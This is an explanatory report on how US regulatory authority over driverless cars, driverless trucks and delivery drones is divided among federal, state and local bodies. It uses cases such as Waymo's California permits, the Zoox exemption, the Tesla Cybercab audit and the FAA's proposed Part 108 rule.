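# Split regulatory authority over autonomous systems, and the gaps between agencies

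## What it means for authority to be split

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that fly their own routes and some medical software. Few of these systems have a single regulator. One agency typically has power over the machine, another over whoever operates it and another over the service it provides, and each can act only on its own part. This division of authority is older than autonomous systems and also applies to ordinary taxis.

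Suppose a passenger takes a human-driven taxi across San Francisco. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets the car's safety standards and oversees recalls. California registers the car and licenses the driver. The driver also needs a city permit. Under the California Government Code, the driver must have a job or job offer from a taxi company to get that permit, which lapses when the job ends. The city also sets the meter rates. The driver must obey state traffic law and local rules, such as the bans on double parking and stopping in crosswalks that the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) lists for ride-hail drivers.

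If the passenger makes the same trip in a driverless taxi, some of these offices drop out and others come in.

| | Taxi with a human driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The car | NHTSA (standards and recalls); California (registration) | The same |
| The driver | California (driving licence); the city (taxi driver's permit) | No person to license. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the company to deploy the driving system, which NHTSA treats as part of the car |
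| The fare and the service | The city | The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises commercial passenger service |
| The street | State traffic law and city rules on stopping and parking | The same rules, but the state decides where the fleet runs and how large it is |

According to *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy*, a web page of the city's transport agency, SFMTA, San Francisco can neither revoke nor limit the state's permits. Automation has little to do with this loss of control, since ride-hail companies with human drivers, such as Uber, already work under a state permit. Automation mainly changes the driver's row, because in the second trip the car is also the driver.

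NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guide for state legislatures, makes the federal government responsible for vehicles and their equipment, and the states responsible for the human driver and most other aspects of operation. Software that drives could fall under both. NHTSA (2016) addressed such software in a letter to Google, which was planning a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car could meet that definition. NHTSA decided to count the self-driving system as the driver, but in the same passage described it as "an item of motor vehicle equipment".

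Federal and state regulators are already moving into each other's areas of authority. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A person who did that would face a traffic ticket and perhaps the loss of a licence under state law, whereas a recall is the federal remedy for a defective product. NHTSA now also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, much like a driving test. Some states, meanwhile, are moving into vehicle design. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* mentions a New Jersey bill that would require cameras plus at least two additional sensors.

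Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard, would keep the old division. In The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, he argues that the federal government should define and certify the safety of the vehicle while states control its operation on the streets. This division is easy to apply when a person drives, but harder when the vehicle drives itself, because its safety is then largely a matter of how it behaves on the street. A rule about slowing for school buses, for example, could plausibly be federal or state.

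### What a regulator may do

A regulator's remit is the set of subjects, persons and acts over which the law gives it power. American courts enforce the limits of that remit. The 1986 U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* concerned depreciation, the accounting that spreads the cost of telephone equipment over its working life and so affects what customers pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted state regulators to follow its depreciation method. The same equipment carried calls within and between states, and the FCC's supporters argued that slow depreciation under state rules would discourage investment in the whole network.

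The Court did not dismiss that worry, but found it irrelevant because the Communications Act denied the FCC jurisdiction over service within a state, and an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power upon it. The states and the FCC could therefore use different depreciation methods for their shares of the equipment. The same reasoning limits preemption, the displacement of state or local rules by federal law, because an agency can preempt a state's rule only when it acts within its own authority. A federal regulator that sees a danger outside its statute must therefore ask Congress for the power to address it, however serious the danger is.

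An agency's existing rules also limit what it can do until it amends them. In the letter to Google, NHTSA accepted that software could be the driver for purposes of the federal brake standard. But the standard required a foot control for the brakes, and the software, as NHTSA observed, "will have neither feet nor hands". NHTSA could not remove that requirement through interpretation, so it needed a rulemaking, the formal procedure in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) dates the proposal to amend the brake standard to June 2026, more than ten years after the letter.

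### The lines along which legislatures draw remits

NHTSA regulates a type of object, motor vehicles and their equipment. Other agencies regulate the operator, as when state offices license drivers and medical boards license doctors. The CPUC regulates robotaxis as a service, so its authority begins when a car carries passengers, while the DMV oversees the same car on an empty test run. In the telephone case, authority was divided by location, with one regulator for traffic within a state and another for traffic across its borders.

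An agency's remit can also depend on what a maker says its product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Lawyers call the purpose a maker declares or shows for a product its intended use. The FDA's device rules therefore cover a wristband sold to detect a heart disorder but can exclude nearly the same wristband sold to track heart rate for fitness.

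Finally, legislatures sometimes assign authority by the kind of harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices across business, with exceptions that include banks and airlines. The textbook chapter at Open Textbooks for Hong Kong contrasts the FTC's general jurisdiction with the narrower task of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees securities and the stock exchanges. The securities commission is a sector regulator, which covers a single field of activity. A ban on deceptive practices is closer to a cross-sector rule, which applies to a technology or practice in every field, as data protection law does.

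Nobody designed the lines between agencies as a set. The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Government Leaders to Revisit Financial Regulatory Reform* (2016) describes an American system of financial regulation that grew piecemeal over 150 years in response to separate crises. Product safety looks similar. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, maps eight regulators that oversaw consumer product safety in 2014, including NHTSA, the FDA, the Coast Guard and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. All eight deal with much the same harm, injury from a product, but they oversee different products.

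Most of these lines depend on a thing staying roughly what it is and where it is. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as browsers, accounts and payment services, fits that assumption poorly. An agent that arranges treatment abroad for a patient might compare therapies, book a flight and move money between accounts, which involves medicine, aviation and finance in one task. Its maker may declare no purpose narrower than general assistance, which gives an agency whose remit depends on intended use little basis for authority over it.

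### When regulators act

Two regulators with the same remit can do different work depending on when they step in. Under prior approval, a regulator must say yes before a maker sells a product or a company begins a service. California uses prior approval for robotaxis. SFMTA's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in San Francisco* explains that a company can get a passenger permit from the CPUC only after it holds the underlying permit from the DMV.

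Federal car safety relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers legally declare that their own vehicles meet the standards. The regulator, NHTSA, then tests some vehicles and investigates defects, but it told Google that it does not approve any. Self-certification requires a standard to certify against and a test to check compliance, and NHTSA had neither for some parts of Google's car. One rule required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that the driver could be software, but it had no procedure for testing whether a light is visible to software, so it could not conclude that the car complied.

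The driving itself is a larger omission. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems only in March 2026, and the July article in Claims Journal still describes them as planned. Until NHTSA finishes them, a manufacturer's certificate covers a robotaxi's brakes and lights but not how it drives in traffic.

A maker that wants to depart from a standard, for instance by leaving out the pedals, needs an exemption, which moves it from self-certification to prior approval. It can argue, among other grounds, that its vehicle is overall at least as safe as one that complies. NHTSA must publish the application, take comments and find that an exemption serves the public interest. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Under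 an approach NHTSA announced in June 2025, the agency issues an initial authorisation with operating terms and can change those terms as the driving system develops. The maker gets its first approval sooner but has to return for later ones.

Regulators can also enforce the law after harm, or signs of it, through investigations, recalls and fines. This kind of oversight depends heavily on a flow of reports. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and from June to the end of 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and another 787 involving driver assistance, where a person is still driving. These totals are weak evidence of how dangerous the cars are, because they don't account for miles driven and the crashes are only alleged. According to NHTSA, follow-up with the companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal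 investigations and prompted seven recalls.

Replacing the human driver with software therefore changes when oversight happens as well as who does it. A person has to pass a test before driving alone. Driving software has no federal test to pass, so federal regulators review its driving mainly when something goes wrong. California restores a prior check by requiring permits. In a state without a comparable law, the software may be driving without approval from any public body.

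### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

GAO has official definitions for three of the usual terms for divided authority. Fragmentation means that more than one federal agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and that there is room to improve service delivery. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies to reach them, or target similar beneficiaries. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that two or more agencies or programmes do the same things or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. GAO places the three on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication.

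GAO adds that the definitions do not indicate causes, or whether the effects are good or bad, although "room to improve" in the definition of fragmentation is already a judgement. Still, GAO does not assume that several agencies are too many. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats that in some cases it may be "appropriate or beneficial" for several agencies to work in one area, but criticises other cases, such as the overlapping efforts of 13 agencies against consumer scams.

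GAO wrote these definitions for government programmes such as food aid, housing and job training, and they need care when applied to approvals. Many of the people an approval protects are pedestrians or patients who, unlike the applicant or a programme's beneficiaries, never deal with the agency. A family can get food by qualifying for either of two food programmes, but a company that needs two permits must stop if either regulator refuses. Duplicate programmes mostly waste public money, whereas duplicate approvals take up the applicant's time but may let one reviewer catch a danger that the other missed.

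GAO has nonetheless used the same vocabulary for regulators. Its *Financial Regulation* (2016) describes fragmented responsibilities and overlapping authorities, under which one firm may answer to several regulators depending on its activities. For regulators, it is more useful to define overlap narrowly, as two or more of them having power over the same risk or the same act. A robotaxi company needs permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. Under the narrower definition, the two agencies overlap if both judge whether the car drives safely. They do not overlap if one judges the driving and the other judges only the terms of passenger service, because each risk then has one regulator.

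GAO's terms all describe too many agencies in one place, so they don't cover gaps. A gap is a risk that no regulator has both the power and the information to act on. Explanations of how gaps arise range from slow legislatures to badly matched remits, but this definition fits them all. NHTSA could already act on dangerous defects before it introduced its crash-reporting order in 2021, but it had no reliable way to learn of crashes involving automated driving. It heard about them from the press, police referrals or companies that chose to report them. The order gave it information it could act on with its existing powers. San Francisco officials have information but lack power, because they can see driverless cars block a street but cannot limit the permits. The state can limit them, so this is not yet a gap, but it would become one if city officials' observations never reached the state.

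## Authority divided between vehicle, driver and service: driverless cars

A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs a car that meets federal standards, a state permit for autonomous driving and another for carrying passengers. Airport trips also need the airport's consent. The company meets these requirements in roughly that order, and each body largely trusts that the earlier ones have been met.

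### The California sequence

Federal law applies first. A company can self-certify a car that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and needs no permission at this stage. NHTSA does not regulate fares or decide which cities get a service.

California's DMV issues permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which a commercial service needs. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff decision that cleared Waymo to carry passengers in San Diego, describes the deployment process. The manufacturer names its operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the car can drive itself. The DMV grants the permit if the paperwork is complete and the department is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. To add a new area, the manufacturer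 must apply again and wait for a decision.

The DMV judges whether a car is a danger on the road, not whether a city already has enough taxis or wants robotaxis at all. It asks the manufacturer to certify that the car meets federal standards or has an exemption from them, and doesn't re-examine the brakes itself. A company that gets federal law wrong therefore also has a problem with the state DMV.

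The CPUC then decides whether the company may carry passengers. It treats a robotaxi operator as a charter-party carrier, a category that includes limousines, not as a ride-hail company like Uber. A company can start with a pilot, in which rides are free. To charge for rides without a safety driver, it must hold the DMV's deployment permit, insure the cars and write a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain, for example, what the company will do if one passenger harasses another on a shared ride, how a blind customer will find the right car, and who answers when a rider calls for help.

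The CPUC asks different questions from the DMV. In May 2026, for example, its staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and what happens to riders when the service breaks down. Waymo described age requirements for opening an account, detection inside the car and teams that respond to incidents.

A company's first application for driverless service goes to the commissioners of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Later changes to the safety plan usually go to staff, who, under the CPUC's rules, "need only determine as a technical matter" whether the change fits what the commissioners have already authorised. Waymo has been through the process four times, according to the CPUC.

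| Area Waymo wanted to serve | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the CPUC filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023, by the commissioners |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024, by staff; the commissioners affirmed it in June |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025, by staff |
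| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego; a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026, by staff |

The second permit can clearly add delay. In 2024 Waymo received it seven weeks after the DMV's approval, but for San Diego it took almost nine months, partly because Waymo waited two months to file. CPUC staff wrote that a car's ability to operate safely on public roads is a matter for the DMV, and the CPUC did not reconsider it. The two agencies therefore mostly avoid overlap under the narrow definition. They come closest to it on breakdowns, because Waymo's answer about stranded riders also covered the safety of the public around the car.

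Airports can refuse robotaxi services, because the CPUC's rules for charter-party carriers require the airport's authorisation as well as the state's. San Francisco cannot limit robotaxis on its streets, but it could set terms for them at San Francisco International Airport because it owns the airport. In 2025 the airport gave Waymo a permit in phases, beginning with a specialist behind the wheel and ending with paying passengers.

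On ordinary streets the city may talk to the company or write to the state, but no step in the sequence requires its agreement.

### Texas and Arizona

Texas required no comparable permit until May 2026. A 2017 statute allowed driverless cars if they met federal standards, could obey traffic law, carried a recording device and had insurance. It also barred cities from regulating them. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, created the state authorisation that companies now need to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles grants it based on the company's written statements and a plan for police and firefighters, and can suspend or restrict it if the vehicles endanger the public. A separate state office licenses ride-hail companies, so in Texas, too, different agencies regulate the driving and the service.

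Arizona requires less under its 2021 statute. A company files a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its vehicles meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails. No official has to approve the vehicles' driving first. The state's transport department issues a permit for the ride-hail business. Arizona has kept this light approach even though an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there in 2018.

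California's officials therefore judge the risk before the cars start operating, while those in Texas and Arizona mostly judge it afterwards. But all three states accept the manufacturer's statement that the car meets federal standards. If that statement is wrong, a state permit doesn't correct the error, which remains until NHTSA acts.

### Cars without pedals

Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi with two benches that face each other and no driving controls (Roy, 2026, *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service*). Zoox at first certified that the vehicle met the federal standards, but withdrew the claim after NHTSA opened an investigation. A narrower exemption for demonstrations let it continue offering free rides.

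On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox the commercial exemption. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Zoox could then charge for rides once it had state and local approval. In California, state approval comes from the DMV and the CPUC, so the exemption allowed Zoox to go through the state permitting process but did not replace any part of it.

Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises with no data behind them. The complaint is serious because the exemption depends on the vehicle being as safe as a compliant one. Outsiders would also struggle to settle it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, told ABC News that most robotaxi companies don't report the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

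Congress limited the damage a bad exemption can do by barring a manufacturer from putting more than 2,500 exempt vehicles on the market in any twelve months. The cap lets a company try an unusual design but prevents NHTSA from setting a standard aside for a whole industry one application at a time. The cap is tight for a robotaxi company. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 Zoox vehicles a year, four times what the exemption would allow.

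There are two lawful ways past the cap. Congress could raise it, as some versions of the SELF DRIVE Act would, or NHTSA could amend the standards so that a car without pedals complies and needs no exemption. NHTSA has started amending the standards. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency began eight rulemakings within a year, including on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The existing standards stay in force until NHTSA finishes.

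Tesla did not wait to launch its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, had written on X that the cap would not apply to the Cybercab, without explaining why. On 3 September 2026 the company began carrying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every applicable standard.

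NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The audit is meant to examine the process and technical data behind the certificate, particularly how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. CarScoops' *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026) describes several of them. NHTSA asked how a car without a brake pedal meets the brake standard. It also asked about the mirrors and the turn signals, which have to cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

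The argument that a standard written for human drivers cannot apply to a driverless car is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google, which kept the requirement for a foot control. The agency's current proposal to amend the brake standard would also be largely unnecessary if the standard did not apply to such cars. The argument has some appeal, because a pedal does not protect anyone if nobody will press it, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Roy that no reasonable reading of the standards would let the Cybercab comply.

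NHTSA may not win quickly, or at all. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" and said that regulators could need years to resolve it while the cars kept running. Three former senior NHTSA officials told Roy that the dispute could end up in court, and one added that the agency has not always won such cases. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) puts the money at stake for Tesla at $139 million, which may not deter a company that Roy values at $1.4 trillion.

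Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab and got until 30 October. Ward (2026), in *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*, wrote a week before the deadline that NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation. Tesla has since replied, but CarScoops found only one sentence in the public file, which claimed the whole response as confidential business information. NHTSA can read Tesla's reasoning, but neither the Texas officials who rely on the same certificate nor anyone else can read it in the public file.

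Self-certification puts the burden of regulatory delay on companies that seek permission first. Zoox eventually did so, and waited about a year after withdrawing its claim of compliance before it could charge for rides. Tesla declared that it complied and started service at once, so it can keep operating while the audit continues. A company confident in its legal position has good reason to prefer Tesla's route until NHTSA amends or enforces the standards.

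The division of authority will matter more if Tesla sells the car. Ward reports that the company aims to deliver a few Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. A private owner who rides in one to work is not running a passenger service, so in California the CPUC would have no role. Only the DMV and NHTSA would have authority over the car, and no passenger safety plan would be required.

### The truck that cannot set out triangles

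When a heavy truck breaks down on an American highway, the driver has to switch on the hazard lights, climb out and put warning devices on the road. This rule comes from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies and their drivers, and not from NHTSA or the states. Under FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the driver has ten minutes to place the devices at set points behind and in front of the truck, with special placements near curves and the crests of hills. The truck must carry three reflective triangles or at least six flares.

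A driverless truck can meet every requirement of the warning device rule except placing the devices outside, because it has no driver to get out and do it. Waymo and Aurora, a company that develops driverless trucks, asked to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) refused. Aurora sued, and Truck Drivers US reports that it planned to drop the case when the agency changed its position the next year. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) allowed the beacons for three months from 10 October 2025, to be renewed if nothing went wrong. Aurora then applied to use them for five years.

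FMCSA had to decide whether the beacons would probably be at least as safe as the triangles. Aurora argued, fairly, that triangles blow over and that placing them on foot along a highway is dangerous. But its evidence from the road was thin. Under the first waiver, 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, but their beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total, or about eighteen minutes a truck. There were no crashes in those ten hours, but that is very little evidence of whether a beacon works as well as a triangle. Aurora also submitted two studies of how well such beacons work, one sponsored by Waymo and the other written by Aurora itself.

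The opponents' best point, made by one commenter whom CDLLife quotes, was that a light on the cab, however bright, cannot warn drivers further up the road the way a triangle can. On a straight road at night this may hardly matter, because drivers can see a flashing light from far away. It matters more just past a bend or over the top of a hill, which is why the old rule has special placements for triangles there.

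FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the conditions, which include a backup power source and a five-minute limit for switching on the beacons. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been. This reporting may be the most useful part of the decision, because the waiver period could prove so little.

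The exemption is much broader than the one Zoox received. Any company with equivalent trucks can use it by notifying FMCSA and meeting the conditions, and Aurora alone expects its fleet to grow from about 200 trucks to thousands within the exemption's five years. NHTSA and FMCSA belong to the same department and apply similar safety tests, yet cars without pedals are capped at 2,500 a year and trucks without warning triangles have no such cap. The difference comes from two statutes, and nobody seems to have compared the risks and found the car more dangerous.

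FMCSA's permission is not enough to operate a driverless truck on California's roads. The state's DMV only recently began permitting tests of heavy driverless trucks, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies it approved. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the regulations.

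### Equipment or driver?

The law can treat driving software as part of the vehicle or as its driver. The choice affects who writes the rules and what happens when the software drives badly.

| | If the software is equipment | If the software is a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | NHTSA, for the whole country | Each state |
| Check before use | The maker's own certificate | A test or permit, where the state requires one |
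| Remedy for bad driving | A recall of every vehicle with the fault | A penalty, or a suspended or restricted permit |
| Duties the law places on "the driver" | Nobody clearly holds them | They pass to the software, or to the company behind it |
| Room for state rules | Little, once a federal standard covers the same point | Wide |

The last row may matter most in the long run. Once NHTSA has a standard in effect, the federal vehicle safety statute lets a state keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. No federal standard currently covers how software drives, so this provision does not stop California's DMV from applying its own test of risk. When NHTSA finishes its "behavioral competencies", a company could argue that they displace part of that test. The state would answer that it is licensing a driver, as it always has. Both positions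 are plausible, and a court would probably have to choose between them.

Treating the software only as equipment or only as a driver also leaves gaps. A recall can correct a whole fleet, which no traffic penalty can do, but it is poorly suited to one bad turn. A state can suspend a permit within its own borders, but the same software will keep driving in the next state. It was therefore reasonable for NHTSA to tell Google that the software was both the driver and an item of equipment. Regulators can use both labels as long as they consider each rule's purpose.

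In the three hard examples, though, classifying the software as a driver or as equipment settles little. If Zoox's software counts as a driver, it still has no foot to operate a brake, and neither does the Cybercab's. If Aurora's software counts as a driver, it has a duty to place warning triangles but cannot leave the cab to do so. If it counts as equipment, there may be no driver to owe the duty, but the road behind the truck still has no warning on it. Aurora's application shows how poorly these categories now fit. The company asked for an exemption that would apply even with a human driver in the truck, and it excluded loads that would need a special licence endorsement "if a human driver were present".

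In all three cases, the rule was written for a human body, and a definition of "driver" cannot fix that. An agency has to go through its rules one at a time, work out what each was protecting and find another way to protect it. This is slow, but the Department of Transportation, the parent of both agencies, has at least said that it intends to do more of it. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the department's September 2026 strategy, which includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and federal safety standards.

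### San Diego asks for a say

While federal agencies work out what counts as a driver, many cities complain that nobody consulted them before driverless cars began operating on their streets.

The Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs San Diego's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, was the first there to object to Waymo's expansion. In its protest to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), MTS argued that stalled robotaxis could block streets or trolley tracks, and cited a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example. It also argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade and that cities and counties should have a say in whether such a service comes to them. A taxi industry advisory committee added that taxis already answer to local regulators, while their app-based competitors largely do not.

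Waymo replied that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had already considered and rejected local control, because giving each municipality a veto would produce a patchwork of rules. CPUC staff held that all of these points were outside their authority and did not weigh the merits. They said the DMV was responsible for driving safety, while competition and local control were policy questions that the commissioners could take up in a separate rulemaking already under way.

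When the transit operator, MTS, raised its concern about the trolleys with California's other regulator of driverless cars, that agency referred it to the DMV. The referral correctly reflected how the state divides the work, but the DMV had already approved the San Diego expansion on 21 November 2025, before the power cut that MTS cited. The DMV can still restrict a permit it has granted. But as events unfolded, neither agency's approval required a response to MTS's evidence.

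Waymo's first public rides in San Diego began on 1 September, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). Two weeks later, the city council voted unanimously to ask state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Local transport officials were again asking for more control in November, after California barred Waymo from its freeways and after an incident at a San Diego trolley station, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

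A local power to refuse driverless service altogether is harder to justify than a power over how the service operates. It would invite the argument that MTS made about taxis, in which the regulator of one business asks the state to keep out its competitor. It would also let one city disrupt trips between others, since a ride from San Francisco to San José passes through more than a dozen cities. Local officials also do not speak for all residents. The San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce supported Waymo's application, as did the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, whose members cannot drive.

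The case for some local control over how robotaxis operate is much stronger. A transit agency knows where its tracks run and which junctions jam when a car stops in them, and no state office is likely to know this as well. Local rules about where robotaxis may stop, or about keeping them off the tracks during a power cut, would not amount to a veto. These rules would still vary from place to place, and companies would have to build each city's rules into their software. That is a real burden, but taxis have operated under local permits for decades, and it should be easier to program many sets of stopping rules into a computer than for a taxi driver to remember them.

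Texas has settled by statute how much power cities have over driverless cars, and Austin, where the Cybercab began, has no more power over it than San Diego has over Waymo. In California the question is still formally open in the CPUC's rulemaking on autonomous vehicles. The commissioners can change the policy there, whereas their staff could only apply it. However, the CPUC cannot give cities any of the DMV's authority over how the cars drive, so San Diego would have to persuade the legislature to do that.

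## Authority divided between airspace, radio and land: drones

More authorities have power over a delivery drone than over a robotaxi, because the drone needs radio to fly and passes over the land of people who haven't ordered a delivery. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the aircraft, its pilot and the airspace, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the radio equipment. Cities control the launch site, state law covers most complaints from people on the ground, and security agencies can bring the drone down in some circumstances.

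### From launch pad to doorstep

Suppose a pharmacy delivers medicine by drone from a pad in a shopping centre car park. The city decides under its zoning code whether the pad can be there, and it can limit noise and opening hours at the pad. It has much less power over noise once the drone is in the air, because the flights come under federal environmental review, which the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* explains.

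By then the FAA has registered the aircraft and certified the remote pilot. Its rules also require most drones to broadcast their identity and location, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). The FCC approved the drone's radio before anyone could sell it. The FCC normally worries about interference with other people's signals and the FAA about collisions and crashes, so their work seldom overlaps.

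Whether the drone's camera may lawfully record the gardens it passes over depends mostly on the state. California extended its privacy statute in 2015 to people who enter the airspace above someone's land to record private activity. That year its governor vetoed a bill that would have made it a trespass to fly a drone below 350 feet over private land without consent. Nevada lets landowners sue over some repeated flights below 250 feet, so the same delivery could be a trespass in one state and lawful in another.

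A drone delivery has the customer's consent but not the neighbours'. The neighbours can complain to the city, which does not control the route, or to the FAA, which leaves privacy largely to the states. Their best remedy may be a private lawsuit.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Since 2016, the FAA's Part 107 rule has governed most commercial drones of up to 55 pounds. It requires the pilot, or a chain of observers, to keep the drone in sight. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an operator usually needs an individual waiver before flying farther. The operator describes the flights and shows how it will keep them safe without watching the drone, and the FAA can attach conditions to its approval.

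A waiver of this kind can cover a pipeline inspection but not the pharmacy's delivery, because under Part 107 the FAA cannot waive the sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for pay. The delivery company must qualify as an air carrier under rules the FAA wrote for small airlines. It must then obtain exemptions from requirements that assume a pilot is on board, such as keeping the flight manual in the aircraft. Aurora had a similar problem with its warning triangles.

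Part 108 is meant to replace much of this case-by-case work. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed it in August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Under the proposal, drones of up to 1,320 pounds could fly beyond the operator's sight at or below 400 feet. Operators would need a permit for smaller operations or a certificate for larger and riskier ones. They would be responsible for flights through named supervisors, so they would not need a certified pilot for each drone. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet FAA-accepted technical standards, which is closer to self-certification for cars than to the FAA's usual aircraft approval process.

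None of the proposed requirements is in force. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it. The text sent for review is not public, as *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) pointed out in July, so the final requirements may differ from the proposal.

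The hardest part of the proposal is deciding who gives way. Existing rules require a drone to yield to any crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this for crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically, with exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA's reasoning is that a drone can detect a broadcast from miles away but may miss a glider or crop-duster that is not broadcasting. But the crop-duster's pilot is even less likely to spot a small drone, and cannot yield to one she has not seen. In practice, the proposal would push pilots to buy a broadcasting device, and the FAA might do better to require one explicitly where drones are common.

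An executive order had set an earlier deadline of 1 February 2026, and DroneXL (2026) blames the FAA's failure to meet it on the dispute over right of way. The dates support this explanation. The FAA reopened public comment on the right-of-way provision in January and, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight* (2026), accepted comments until 11 February, ten days after the deadline. The dispute does not obviously explain why the White House has since spent nearly five months on the rule.

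### The air above a garden

A drone at 200 feet is in airspace that the FAA regulates, but that space may also belong to the landowner. American law has never set a height at which the landowner's rights end.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1946 decision in *United States v. Causby*. The Causbys raised chickens near an airfield at Greensboro, North Carolina, and landing military aircraft passed 83 feet above their property. The noise frightened about 150 chickens into flying into the walls and dying, and the family gave up the business. The Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns everything up to the sky, because it would expose every airline to countless trespass suits, but held that the Causbys owned at least the space they could occupy or use in connection with their land. Flights so low and so frequent that they directly interfered with the use of the land were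 a taking of property, for which the government had to pay.

The Court declined to say exactly how far up the Causbys' rights went, and it had no reason to decide when a private company's flight is a trespass. One quiet drone crossing a garden in a few seconds disturbs the people below far less than a bomber flying over their henhouse. A launch pad that sends a hundred drones a day over the same garden is a harder case, and *Causby* suggests that the number of flights would matter as well as their height.

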